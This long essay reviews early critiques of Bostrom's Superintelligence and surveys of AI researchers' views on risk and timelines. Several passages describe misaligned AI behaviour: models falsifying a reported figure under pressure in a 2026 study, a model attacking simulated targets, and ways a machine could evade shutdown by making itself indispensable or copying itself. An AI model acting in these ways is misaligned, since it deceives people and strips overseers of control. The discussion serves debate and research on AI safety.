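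Lawrence complained that Bostrom never defines intelligence. He defined it himself as using information to make decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task. He also doubted that a machine could outdo people in every respect, because some human abilities may come from human limitations. By his rough estimate, a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second but can communicate only about 100 bits a second, a ratio of 10¹³. For a computer of the time, the ratio was about 10. People can therefore communicate very little of what they think and have to guess what others are thinking. If emotional intelligence grew out of that guessing, a machine might be unable to acquire it without the same limit on communication, and a gain in one ability would mean a loss in another.

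Even if that is true, a machine could be dangerous without beating people at everything. Bostrom worried about machines' abilities in strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. Of these, only social manipulation seems likely to depend on the kind of understanding Lawrence had in mind. Lawrence's objection is a good one against Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but it does little to weaken Bostrom's conclusion.

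### How much power intelligence brings

Bostrom pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over the world. Davis answered that the much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule over them. He asked why a superintelligence should not relate to people as an elephant does to a mouse. An obvious weakness of the comparison, noted in the Effective Altruism Forum reply, is that brain size is not the same as intelligence.

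Davis also thought that Bostrom made too much of speed, since "all that running faster does is to save you time". A machine that runs ten times slower can do all the same things if its owner will wait ten times as long. This is true of what a machine can eventually compute, but in any contest the slower side loses while it waits. Bensinger imagined a group of AI scientists whose only advantage was thinking a million times faster than people, which would let them do some 2,700 years of thinking in a day. He conceded in a note that if a discovery required a new particle accelerator, the time needed to build it might matter more than the speed of thought. Much of science is like that, so his figure is better read as an upper limit than as an estimate. Even so, a machine with a far smaller advantage could win in areas such as hacking or financial trading, where almost nothing has to be built.

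Davis thought that Bostrom credited a superintelligence with near-omnipotence. Bensinger replied that Bostrom claimed only a decisive advantage, like the one people have over chimpanzees. Davis was not persuaded, and in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, he attributed to Bostrom and Yudkowsky the idea that "if you're smart enough you get to be God". He said that Neolithic villagers could kill a genius from 2019 who was placed in their village, no matter how much he knew. Bensinger had given nearly the opposite example, in which a person who travels back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology they want could conceivably come to dominate the age.

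Both stories are believable because the visitors bring different things. Davis's genius arrives alone and without tools, among people who have no use for him. A company that builds an AI system wants to use it, and will give it computers, a network connection and perhaps money to spend. Davis has the stronger argument about intelligence alone, but whether a machine could gain power in practice depends a good deal on what its owners give it, which his village story omits.

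Lawrence's argument for a limit was about prediction:

1. Intelligent decisions depend on predicting what will follow from them.
2. Any model of a complicated world leaves things out, so its errors grow as it looks further ahead.
3. Past some point, extra computation hardly improves the forecast.
4. There is therefore a limit to how intelligent anything can be.

In weather forecasting, for example, an error that starts at ε and grows as εe^(λt) reaches the largest tolerable size D after T = (1/λ) ln(D/ε). Making the initial error ten times smaller adds only 2.3/λ to T, however good the forecast already was. If errors double every two days, a tenfold improvement in the starting data extends the forecast by less than a week.

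The premises are sound for systems that behave in this way, and they are a useful corrective to stories in which a superintelligence foresees everything. But the limit applies to people as well, so the important question is how far above human ability it lies. Lawrence agreed with Bostrom that it was probably far above. An opponent also does not have to see very far ahead to win. A chess program cannot calculate to the end of the game, but it beats every human player by looking somewhat further ahead.

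### Understanding morality and following it

The most influential part of Davis's review concerns ethics. His argument was roughly this:

1. Bostrom's superintelligence is a master manipulator of people.
2. A good manipulator has to understand what people consider moral, because anyone who comes across as amoral is at a great disadvantage.
3. Once a machine has that understanding, making it behave accordingly should pose no great technical difficulty.
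4. So anyone who can build Bostrom's machine should also be able to make it behave decently.

Davis thought that understanding ordinary human ethics was "one of the easier problems facing AI". Bostrom had stressed that a programmer must ultimately define moral terms by operations on memory registers. Davis replied that people in the 1960s had used the same sort of argument to show that machines could never be intelligent. Bostrom had also used the difficulty of computer vision to suggest how hard ethics would be, although his own scenario assumes that somebody has solved vision. Davis was right about this. Nobody can define a cat in code either, and the lack of a definition is no more of an obstacle for kindness than for cats if a system can learn both from examples.

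Bensinger disputed the third step. A machine could understand morality "without thereby becoming moral", he wrote, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Suppose a system can estimate m(a), how wrong people would think an action a, but training rewards it by some other quantity r(a). Training then reinforces the use of m only where it raises r. If r is sales, understanding morality well helps the system predict which lies customers will forgive. A designer who wants the system to behave well has to include m in the reward and ensure that the system cannot score well by merely making its actions look right.

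Bensinger added that designers who try to define good behavior before the machine is intelligent are stuck with their own clumsy definitions, while those who wait and ask the machine need a reason to trust its answer. Ethics also differs from vision because people disagree about the right answers, and a machine may get them wrong without losing any of its power.

Language models have since shown that each man was partly right. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to moral questions and generally did what its users meant instead of what they literally said. He concluded that people at MIRI had overestimated how hard it would be to specify human values. Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of, and that the hard part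 was getting those values into its preferences. But a colleague conceded that neither of them had expected machines to use language so well so early.

That concession weakens Bensinger's point about the order of events. Machines with an ordinary person's grasp of ethics arrived well before superintelligence, while their makers could still retrain them. Designers therefore do not have to choose between writing a definition by hand and relying on a machine already too powerful to correct.

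Bensinger's central distinction has held up better. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested it directly with 248 scenarios in which some pressure makes the wrong action attractive. In one, Dana works at a hospital where emergency patients wait 38 minutes on average, and a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, depends on reporting an average below 30. The researcher asked OLMo-3, a small open model, what Dana should do, and in a separate conversation told it that it was Dana and had to choose. It consistently judged that Dana should report the true figure, but as Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

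Under pressure, OLMo-3 took the action it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's checks, more often than when Reblitz-Richardson removed the pressure. A Llama model from Meta also showed this gap. Tulu 3, which another organization trained from the same underlying Llama model, showed no gap that the test could detect. Pressure can therefore lead a model to act against its own moral judgment, but whether this happens depends on how people train it, which is encouraging for Davis. Part of the gap may arise because the models explained their moral judgments before giving them but had to act by naming a single letter. When they reasoned about the stakes before acting, they chose the wrong action less often.

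These were small models answering multiple-choice questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of systems that carry out tasks by themselves, reports a wider gap in such systems, where models that do well on tests of moral judgment can act destructively when goals conflict. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that a much more capable model often attacked targets in simulations even when, if asked, it said that this would harm real people. Davis's third step does not hold as he wrote it. There is a technical difficulty, but these results do not suggest that it is insoluble.

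### Machines with one simple goal

Lawrence rejected the paperclip machine for a different reason. Ordinary people balance several conflicting goals and revise them as circumstances change. A machine that pursued one simple goal at any cost would be worse at this than people are, so it would not be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition.

This changes what the machine is called but does not make it any safer. A system could be bad at weighing goals and still be better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering, and Bostrom's argument would still apply to it. Lawrence made a stronger argument from his experience of building machine-learning systems. He observed that their objective functions suit narrow tasks such as classification and do not correspond well to the "final goal" of a general intelligence. Bostrom's examples do tend to assume that a machine will pursue exactly the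 goal its designer specified. If it may instead end up with a mixture of aims that nobody chose, the simple paperclip story is less likely, but its designers also know less about what it will do.

Bostrom and Lawrence disagreed most sharply about how an intelligent machine should act under uncertainty. Bostrom imagined a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips. Because a sensible reasoner never puts the chance of a miscount at exactly zero, the machine never stops checking its count and uses up the world's resources. Lawrence thought this was the opposite of intelligent behavior, because acting uses energy and waiting is often the right response when the outcome is uncertain.

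Lawrence and Bostrom disagree about one term in the calculation. Suppose another check raises the probability of success by δ and carries a penalty c, measured on the same scale, for the resources it uses. The machine should check again only while δ is greater than c. Each check adds less than the one before, so with any fixed penalty above zero the machine eventually stops. If its objective includes only paperclips, c is zero and it always has a reason to check again. Lawrence's definition of intelligence includes saving energy, so he assumed a penalty that Bostrom feared a designer would leave out.

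### Dead people and off switches

Davis also proposed two safeguards. One was to choose a group of admirable people who are now dead, let the machine read their biographies, and tell it not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They have to be dead so that the machine cannot change their minds. Davis offered this only as a minimum standard, enough to rule out exterminating or enslaving people. He preferred it to Bostrom's hope that a superintelligence might discover a better morality than ours, because such a morality might recommend replacing us. He wrote that he would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700.

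Davis proposed forbidding a machine from doing what certain people, now dead, would have considered immoral. The idea was better than it sounds. Bensinger noted that Bostrom also wanted to tie a machine's values to something at a fixed time, so that the machine could not alter them. No program in 2014 could have interpreted Davis's instruction, but a modern language model can. The rule has trouble with cases that those people never considered. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* gives the example of a machine that builds a second machine with slightly weaker safeguards. Most people might call that foolish but not immoral, so the rule might not forbid it.

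A powerful planner would also find the rule's gaps more often than a person would. Suppose the machine misjudges the panel's opinion of one harmful plan in a million. If it considers a billion harmful plans, about a thousand will pass the rule, and it will carry out one of them if that plan serves its goal better than any harmless one. The rule would be sensible guidance for a machine that already aimed to behave well, but it is much less reliable as a filter on one that does not.

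Davis's other safeguard was an off switch inside the machine, placed where the machine could not reach it, that would cut the power on a signal or, "if you want something more dramatic", set off a small grenade. He argued that people can always install one because they build the machine.

Davis's grenade would work, but somebody has to decide to use it. If a machine expects to achieve V while it is running, and there is a probability p that someone will switch it off first, then preventing the shutdown is worth up to pV to it. The machine could do this without finding the grenade. The Effective Altruism Forum reply lists other methods: behaving well until the world depends on it too much to turn it off, building a copy elsewhere that has no switch, or acting before anyone can reach the button. Bensinger argued that a shutdown button is useful only together with "corrigibility", meaning that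 the machine does not resist correction. The grenade is a good answer for a robot in a laboratory, but not for a program that can copy itself to other computers, because there is no single place to put it.

Davis still told AI Impacts in 2019 that it was not very difficult to build a machine that people could turn off, but he allowed two exceptions. Malicious people might build machines without a switch, or turning a machine off might be very disruptive, as when it runs the power grid. The second exception is a large one, because businesses have good reason to depend on systems that work well. In his review, Davis had wanted power grids and nuclear weapons to be controlled only by conventional, well-understood programs.

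He did not think these safeguards settled the matter. "Something can always go wrong", he wrote, and he did not object to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, like the Asilomar guidelines that biologists drew up for genetic engineering. He did not expect them to affect anyone's work for a long time, but such rules were still much more drastic than anything in the open letter that Bostrom and Musk signed three months later.

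### Objections that do not depend on a date

Lawrence did share one argument with Ng, which is that nobody can usefully prepare for technology so far ahead. His example was Jules Verne, who in 1865 correctly imagined Americans traveling to the moon but sent them there with an enormous gun. Lawrence thought detailed plans for superintelligence would go wrong in the same way, because research is exploration and rarely ends up where its funders expect. The example only partly supports him, because a spacecraft must reach much the same speed to escape the Earth's gravity whether it leaves by gun or by rocket. Someone in 1865 could therefore have done useful work on that part of the problem. In 2016 it was an open question whether AI safety had any parts like that.

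Lawrence himself feared machines that already existed. Deep networks had improved mainly because they now had far more data and computing power, and much of the data was personal. Even without superintelligence, companies could use this data to predict people's behavior, perhaps better than those people could themselves. He concluded that rules on data were the most obvious way to steer AI, and was struck that Bostrom's book left them out. This omission is a serious gap in a book about controlling AI, but it does not show that the danger Bostrom discussed is unreal.

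Most of the other objections, unlike Ng's joke about Mars, would stand even if superintelligence were ten years away. Davis expected human-level AI to take a long time, and told AI Impacts that he would be surprised to see it within 50 years. But he also put the chance that autonomous AI would be one of humanity's major problems in the next 200 years at less than one in a hundred. If he thought human-level AI had an even chance of arriving in that time, he must have put the chance that it would then become such a problem at less than one in fifty. Because 200 years is so long, the expected delay can explain little of his confidence, which must come mainly from his belief that people can control what they build.

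When the interviewer asked what would change his mind, Davis said that startling progress in machine understanding would lead him to predict earlier dates. He would be impressed by a program that could read a simple story or watch a film and answer questions about it, both of which programs can now do. He would also reconsider the danger if some kinds of AI turned out to have an inherent tendency to pursue purposes of their own, which seemed to him "wildly unlikely".

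## What surveys of researchers found

Surveys are the best evidence of how many researchers were skeptical of AI risk, because interviews and reviews show only why particular researchers were. Some surveys covered only when human-level AI would arrive, while others also covered whether it would be dangerous.

### Bostrom's own survey

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran one of the surveys that Bostrom cited in *Superintelligence*. They invited about 550 people in late 2012 and early 2013 (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of HLMI, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They then divided 100 percentage points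 among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies | Even chance of HLMI (median) | Chance of an extremely bad outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
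| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |

In Müller and Bostrom's summary, experts saw about a one-in-three chance that the result would be bad or extremely bad. But about two-thirds of the replies came from participants in the philosophy and general-intelligence conferences, whose interests were unusual among AI researchers at the time.

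The answers of the 29 most-cited researchers are better evidence of mainstream opinion. Their median dates were 2024 for a 10 percent chance of HLMI, 2050 for a 50 percent chance and 2070 for a 90 percent chance. On average, they put the probability of a good outcome at 60 percent, a neutral one at 19 percent, one that was bad on balance at 13 percent and existential catastrophe at 8 percent. They also doubted that progress would be sudden, giving a median 5 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years of HLMI and a 50 percent chance within 30 years.

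The invitation may have put off some skeptics because it named Bostrom's forthcoming book, whose subtitle includes the word "Dangers". Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI for decades, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom wrote again to 28 people who had not replied, to check whether other skeptics had stayed away. Only three answered. None gave dates late enough to suggest that they had, but three answers are too few to settle the question.

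Researchers had long been divided about the danger. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll that the AI pioneer Donald Michie took of 67 British and American computer scientists in about 1972. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

### One question and two headlines

Etzioni thought Bostrom's survey misrepresented the field, so he ran his own in March 2016. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous form on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, people it had honored for sustained contributions to the field, and 80 (41 percent) replied. The form quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and contained one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"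 Nobody chose the next 10 years, 6 people chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never.

In September, Etzioni published these results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he added the 54 to the 20 and counted 74 of 80, or 92.5 percent, as not expecting superintelligence in the foreseeable future.

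Dafoe and Russell replied that the same answers could have appeared under a very different headline, "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". They added the same 54 people to the 6 who expected it sooner, which makes 60 of 80. Russell was one of the 54, so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people warning about AI as evidence that experts were not worried.

Neither headline follows from the answers. The survey had no "perhaps" option, so someone who thought superintelligence slightly more likely than not to arrive eventually would probably have chosen "more than 25 years" without thinking it inevitable. Etzioni's error was larger, because he reported respondents' views on danger without having asked about them.

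Etzioni asked only about the arrival of superintelligence, but the risk also depends on how likely it is to cause a catastrophe if it arrives. Two fellows who both expected superintelligence in 40 years would have given the same answer even if one thought it had a 30 percent chance of ending in disaster and the other thought it would be harmless. Only the 20 respondents who answered "never", a quarter of the total, had implicitly rejected the danger.

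A late forecast for HLMI does not reliably indicate a lack of concern about its risks. In the 2014 World Economic Forum article that called for decades of safety research, Muehlhauser mentioned that he and his co-author expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to.

Etzioni's results also fit Bostrom's quite well. In 2013, the most-cited researchers gave 2050 as the median date for an even chance of HLMI. That was 37 years away, and HLMI is a much lower bar than superintelligence, so most people with that view would have told Etzioni that superintelligence was "more than 25 years" away. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute in Oxford, reported that Dafoe and Russell had compared the two surveys in more detail and found them similar.

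As evidence about danger, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that more than half of the most-cited researchers in Bostrom's survey had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15 percent or higher. This evidence is relevant, unlike Etzioni's dates, but limited. It combines existential catastrophe with outcomes that are merely bad on balance, and it comes from 29 people. Even if they had been a random sample of the hundred, the margin of error for a share near one half would have been about 15 percentage points.

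Etzioni also complained that pessimists often overlook AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell answered that nobody accuses nuclear engineers who study possible meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity.

*MIT Technology Review* added a response from Etzioni, dated 2 November 2016, to the end of his critics' article. He apologized for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted an earlier apology by email. He thought the two sides now agreed that they should avoid personal attacks, that claims about AI risk needed data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He maintained that his article had offered "unique data on this topic". He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences, but did not respond to the objection that his survey had no question about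 risk.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh also suspected that Bostrom's respondents were too enthusiastic, and he tested this with a better question than Etzioni's. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports answers from 200 authors at two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts, collected in January and February 2017, but gives no response rates. Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI. The median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI authors, 2065 among the roboticists, and 2039 among more than 500 readers of a news website. The readers' date was almost the same as the 2040 median in Bostrom's full sample. Walsh was therefore right that mainstream researchers expected HLMI later than Bostrom's summary suggested, although they differed from the most-cited researchers by only about a decade. He did not ask whether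 HLMI would be dangerous.

### Important, but not yet worth working on

A larger survey in 2016 did include questions about danger. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and received 352 replies (21 percent). They did not mention the subject in the invitation and gave each person a random selection of the questions to keep the survey short.

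Their definition of HLMI was stricter than Bostrom's. It required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Taken together, the answers implied a 10 percent chance of this within 9 years and an even chance within 45 years, which is 2061. To get these figures, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve F_i(t) to each person's answers, giving the probability of HLMI by year t, and averaged the curves:

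F(t) = (1/n) Σ F_i(t)

The year in which the average forecast, F(t), reaches 50 percent may not be one that many respondents would have chosen. If a tenth of them were certain that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive within nine years and the rest were certain it would not, the average probability would be 10 percent, though nobody held that view. The actual respondents disagreed widely. Those with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with first degrees from North America.

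Grace and colleagues also asked for the probabilities of five long-run outcomes. The median answers were 20 percent for an extremely good outcome, 25 percent for a good one, 20 percent for a neutral one, 10 percent for a bad one and 5 percent for an extremely bad one, "e.g., human extinction". (These add up to only 80 percent because each median was calculated separately.) Most respondents were therefore optimists, but unlike some of the public skeptics, the typical optimist did not dismiss catastrophe as a fantasy.

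The most useful questions for the 2014–2017 dispute were about Russell's argument. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, gives the exact wording on its page *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Respondents read a passage in which Russell says the concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. The passage includes the argument about unconstrained variables that Muehlhauser quoted to LeCun, and adds that a capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources to do its job. It ends by comparing the result to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Grace and colleagues then asked whether the argument pointed at an important problem, and how valuable it was to work on that problem today compared with other problems in AI.

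| Is it an important problem? | | How valuable is work on it today? | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable than other problems | 22% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| Very important | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% |

Seventy percent of the researchers surveyed thought Russell had identified a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63 percent thought working on it was less valuable than working on other problems, and only about 8 percent thought it was more valuable. A third rated the problem harder than other problems in AI, and only a quarter rated it easier.

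AI Impacts described the survey results as "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments, noting that a third of respondents rated AI safety work at least as valuable as other work. That reading is generous, since nearly twice as many rated it less valuable. Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, took the answers to mean that researchers found the argument plausible but saw little point in acting on it yet. He suggested that they might resemble people who buy luxuries despite agreeing that the poor need the money more than they themselves need the luxuries.

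More charitably, a researcher could agree with Russell, expect HLMI in 45 years, and conclude that people would work on the problem more effectively once they knew what such machines looked like. Ng and Lawrence made this argument about premature work, and it seems to have been much more common among ordinary researchers than outright denial of the danger. Researchers who held this view were also the most likely to be persuaded by a list of practical research problems.

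Grace and colleagues ran their survey from 3 May to 28 June 2016, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared on 21 June. Only people who replied in the last eight days could have read it before answering, so the survey is a good record of machine-learning researchers' views before the paper appeared.

On a broader question, 48 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and 12 percent wanted a lower one. This can be consistent with the low value that respondents put on Russell's problem, because the two questions made different comparisons. Someone who thought that safety deserved 3 percent of the field's effort when it received 1 percent would want more of it, but would still think that most other problems deserved more. The definition of safety research was also broad. It covered research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, and the examples included making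 algorithms easier to interpret, studying how policy could maximize the public benefits of AI, and research on long-term existential risks. A respondent could favor the other kinds of research without favoring work on existential risks.

AI Impacts also asked respondents what people get wrong about AI, and 74 answered. The most common answer, from 13 of them, was that people underestimate how far away general AI is. Eleven said people wrongly expect AI to control humans or come into conflict with them, and 6 said people wrongly expect it to be human-like or sentient. Some respondents therefore shared the complaints that the famous skeptics Ng, Brooks and Etzioni made in public.

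### What changed after 2016

Researchers have since repeated several of these questions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences, conducted mostly in autumn 2019. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports two more surveys by AI Impacts, from summer 2022 and October 2023.

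| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 (21%) | 524 (20%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Publication venues | NIPS, ICML | The same two | The same two | Those two and four others |
| Even chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Extremely good outcome (median) | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad outcome (median) | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Want more priority for safety research | 49% | – | 68% | 70% |

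The columns are not fully comparable. In 2019, most respondents were asked about a weaker kind of HLMI, in which machines do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In 2023, AI Impacts added four venues, but respondents who had published at the original two gave answers very similar to those of the full sample. Half of the 2023 respondents were shown bias in AI as an extra example of a safety topic, but this did not change how many wanted more safety research. The 49 percent for 2016 comes from the later report; the original paper gave 48 percent.

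The median estimate of an extremely bad outcome has hardly moved. It fell to 2 percent in 2019, three years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so the paper does not seem to have alarmed the field. But the median does not show how high the largest estimates are. In 2023 the median was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent, as they would be if ten people answered 0, 0, 0, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20 and 44 percent. Müller and Bostrom reported means, and their 2013 figure for the most-cited researchers, 8 percent, is very close to the 2023 mean. The mean was higher in 2022, at 14 percent.

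Views on safety research changed much more. In 2016 just under half of respondents wanted it to have higher priority, and by 2022 more than two-thirds did. The share who called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field rose from 39 percent in 2016 to 54 percent in 2023. Respondents also came to see more value in working on it immediately, but even in 2023 they did not generally think this more valuable than work on other problems.

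The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 cannot explain most of this change. Respondents' support for safety research had already reached 68 percent that summer, and it rose by only 2 points over the following year, even as their forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer. Most of the change therefore came between 2016 and the summer of 2022. The 2016 paper and the research that followed it may have contributed, as may progress in AI itself. The field also grew quickly, and many researchers publishing in 2022 had not been publishing in 2016. Because each survey sampled new people, the results cannot show how much of the change came from researchers changing their minds and how much from people joining the field with different views.

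Only Zhang and colleagues surveyed the same people again. They wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016 and matched the answers of 49 to their earlier ones. The year by which this group gave HLMI an even chance moved from 2062 to 2076. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that three years of rapid progress had made these researchers expect HLMI sooner.

In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55 percent of researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research, and 58 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. At least some respondents must have held both views, which are consistent if they thought the public worried about the wrong things.

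In a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguistics researchers, 36 percent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64 percent disagreed. Grace and colleagues cite this result in their later report.

### Why experts disagree

The repeated surveys reveal little about respondents' reasons. Field (2025) asked about those reasons directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the conference formerly called NIPS, and 111 replied, about 10 percent. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

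Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42 percent agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about". If the same people answered both questions, at least 19 percent agreed with both statements. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that could happen before AGI, or may have considered concern about risk a professional duty. Forty-three percent thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 35 percent thought that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

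Many respondents did not know the safety literature well. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, a central step in Bostrom's argument. Fifty-eight percent had at most heard of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when checking its work properly takes too many resources to do often. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had listed it among its five problems about eight years earlier. Only 15 percent of the people who knew the term well agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

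Field concludes that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The figures support this for the belief that we can always turn AI off, which had a correlation of −0.30 with familiarity with instrumental convergence. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in those answers. The figures don't support his conclusion for the belief that AGI is too far away to worry about, where the correlation was only −0.14 and not statistically significant.

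Even where the correlation was stronger, it is also unclear that knowledge caused the concern. People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and the sample included ten safety researchers whose job requires it. Field had some respondents read a short passage by Russell and others a short news article that did not mention existential risk. None of the texts changed their views by a statistically significant amount. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result does not suggest that skeptics simply had not heard the case for worrying about AI risk.

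### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

Ng, Brooks and Etzioni all relied on the claim that human-level AI was far away, and most respondents in 2016 agreed it was decades off. Enough time has passed to check some of their more specific forecasts.

Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade and pass plagiarism detectors. The combined forecast was a 50 percent chance by early 2026. Language models could do this by 2023, so the forecast was about three years too late. That is respectable for a ten-year forecast, but it depends on averaging two very different sets of answers. Respondents who named the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent gave a median of 7 years, or 2023. Those who estimated the chance for particular years put it at only 25 percent within 10 years and 50 percent within 20.

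The forecasts for mathematics were much too late. Respondents saw an even chance that AI would match the best contestants in the Putnam competition, a hard contest for undergraduates, in about 34 years, or 2050. They expected AI to take 43 years, until 2059, to routinely choose and prove publishable theorems without help. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts added a question about solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems without human input, and respondents expected AI to do this about 20 years after it wrote its first best-selling novel. AI systems passed the Putnam level long ago, and by late 2026 they had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

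Respondents were too optimistic about robots. They expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee by about the start of 2022, but in late 2023 researchers still expected this within the next ten years.

The respondents' most striking forecast was about their own job. Their combined answers gave an even chance that the work of an AI researcher would be fully automated within 80 years among those who had studied in Europe, 109 years among those who had studied in Asia, and 124 years among those who had studied in North America, which means between 2096 and 2140. The survey defined full automation as machines doing the whole job better and more cheaply than people, and that has not happened. But by late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research, with people directing and checking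 the work, so it would be surprising if the rest took another 70 years.

Alexander suggested that researchers put their own job last because they knew its difficulties in detail, while they imagined writing a best-seller only vaguely. That would explain why their forecast for AI research was too late. It also bears on the public skeptics' arguments, because someone who knows a technology's current weaknesses well, as Ng knew those of machine translation, can be too confident that they will last. The respondents were most mistaken about AI research, and that forecast would have given the most warning because AI research was the job that mattered most for Good's intelligence explosion.

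### How much the wording matters

The forecast for AI research is also inconsistent with other answers in the same survey. Grace and colleagues defined HLMI as requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, including the tasks that make up AI research. HLMI therefore cannot arrive before machines can do AI research, so it cannot reach a 50 percent probability sooner. Yet respondents gave an even chance of HLMI in 45 years and of automated AI research in 80 years or more.

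They were just as inconsistent about jobs in general. Some respondents were asked when all occupations, rather than all tasks, would be automated, after first considering particular jobs such as truck driver and surgeon. Their combined answers gave an even chance of this within 122 years, nearly three times as long as for HLMI. Among those who gave probabilities for fixed dates, the median chance within 20 years was 10 percent for all tasks and 0.01 percent for all jobs. The gap remained in 2023, when respondents gave an even chance of automating all tasks by 2047 and all jobs by 2116.

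Researchers' forecasts depended on how the question was phrased. In 2016, respondents asked how many years it would take until high-level machine intelligence was 50 percent likely to exist gave a median of 40. Those asked for the probability that it would exist in 40 years answered 30 percent instead of 50. In 2023, the first phrasing put the 50 percent point 17 years away, and the second put it at 34.

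A skeptic could therefore accurately quote 2138 from the 2016 survey, and a worried researcher could accurately quote 2061. (Alexander gave the dates as 2139 and 2062.) The answers are good evidence that researchers had no settled views about timing, but much weaker evidence for any particular date. They count against confident claims that human-level AI was centuries away, and also against confident claims that it was near.

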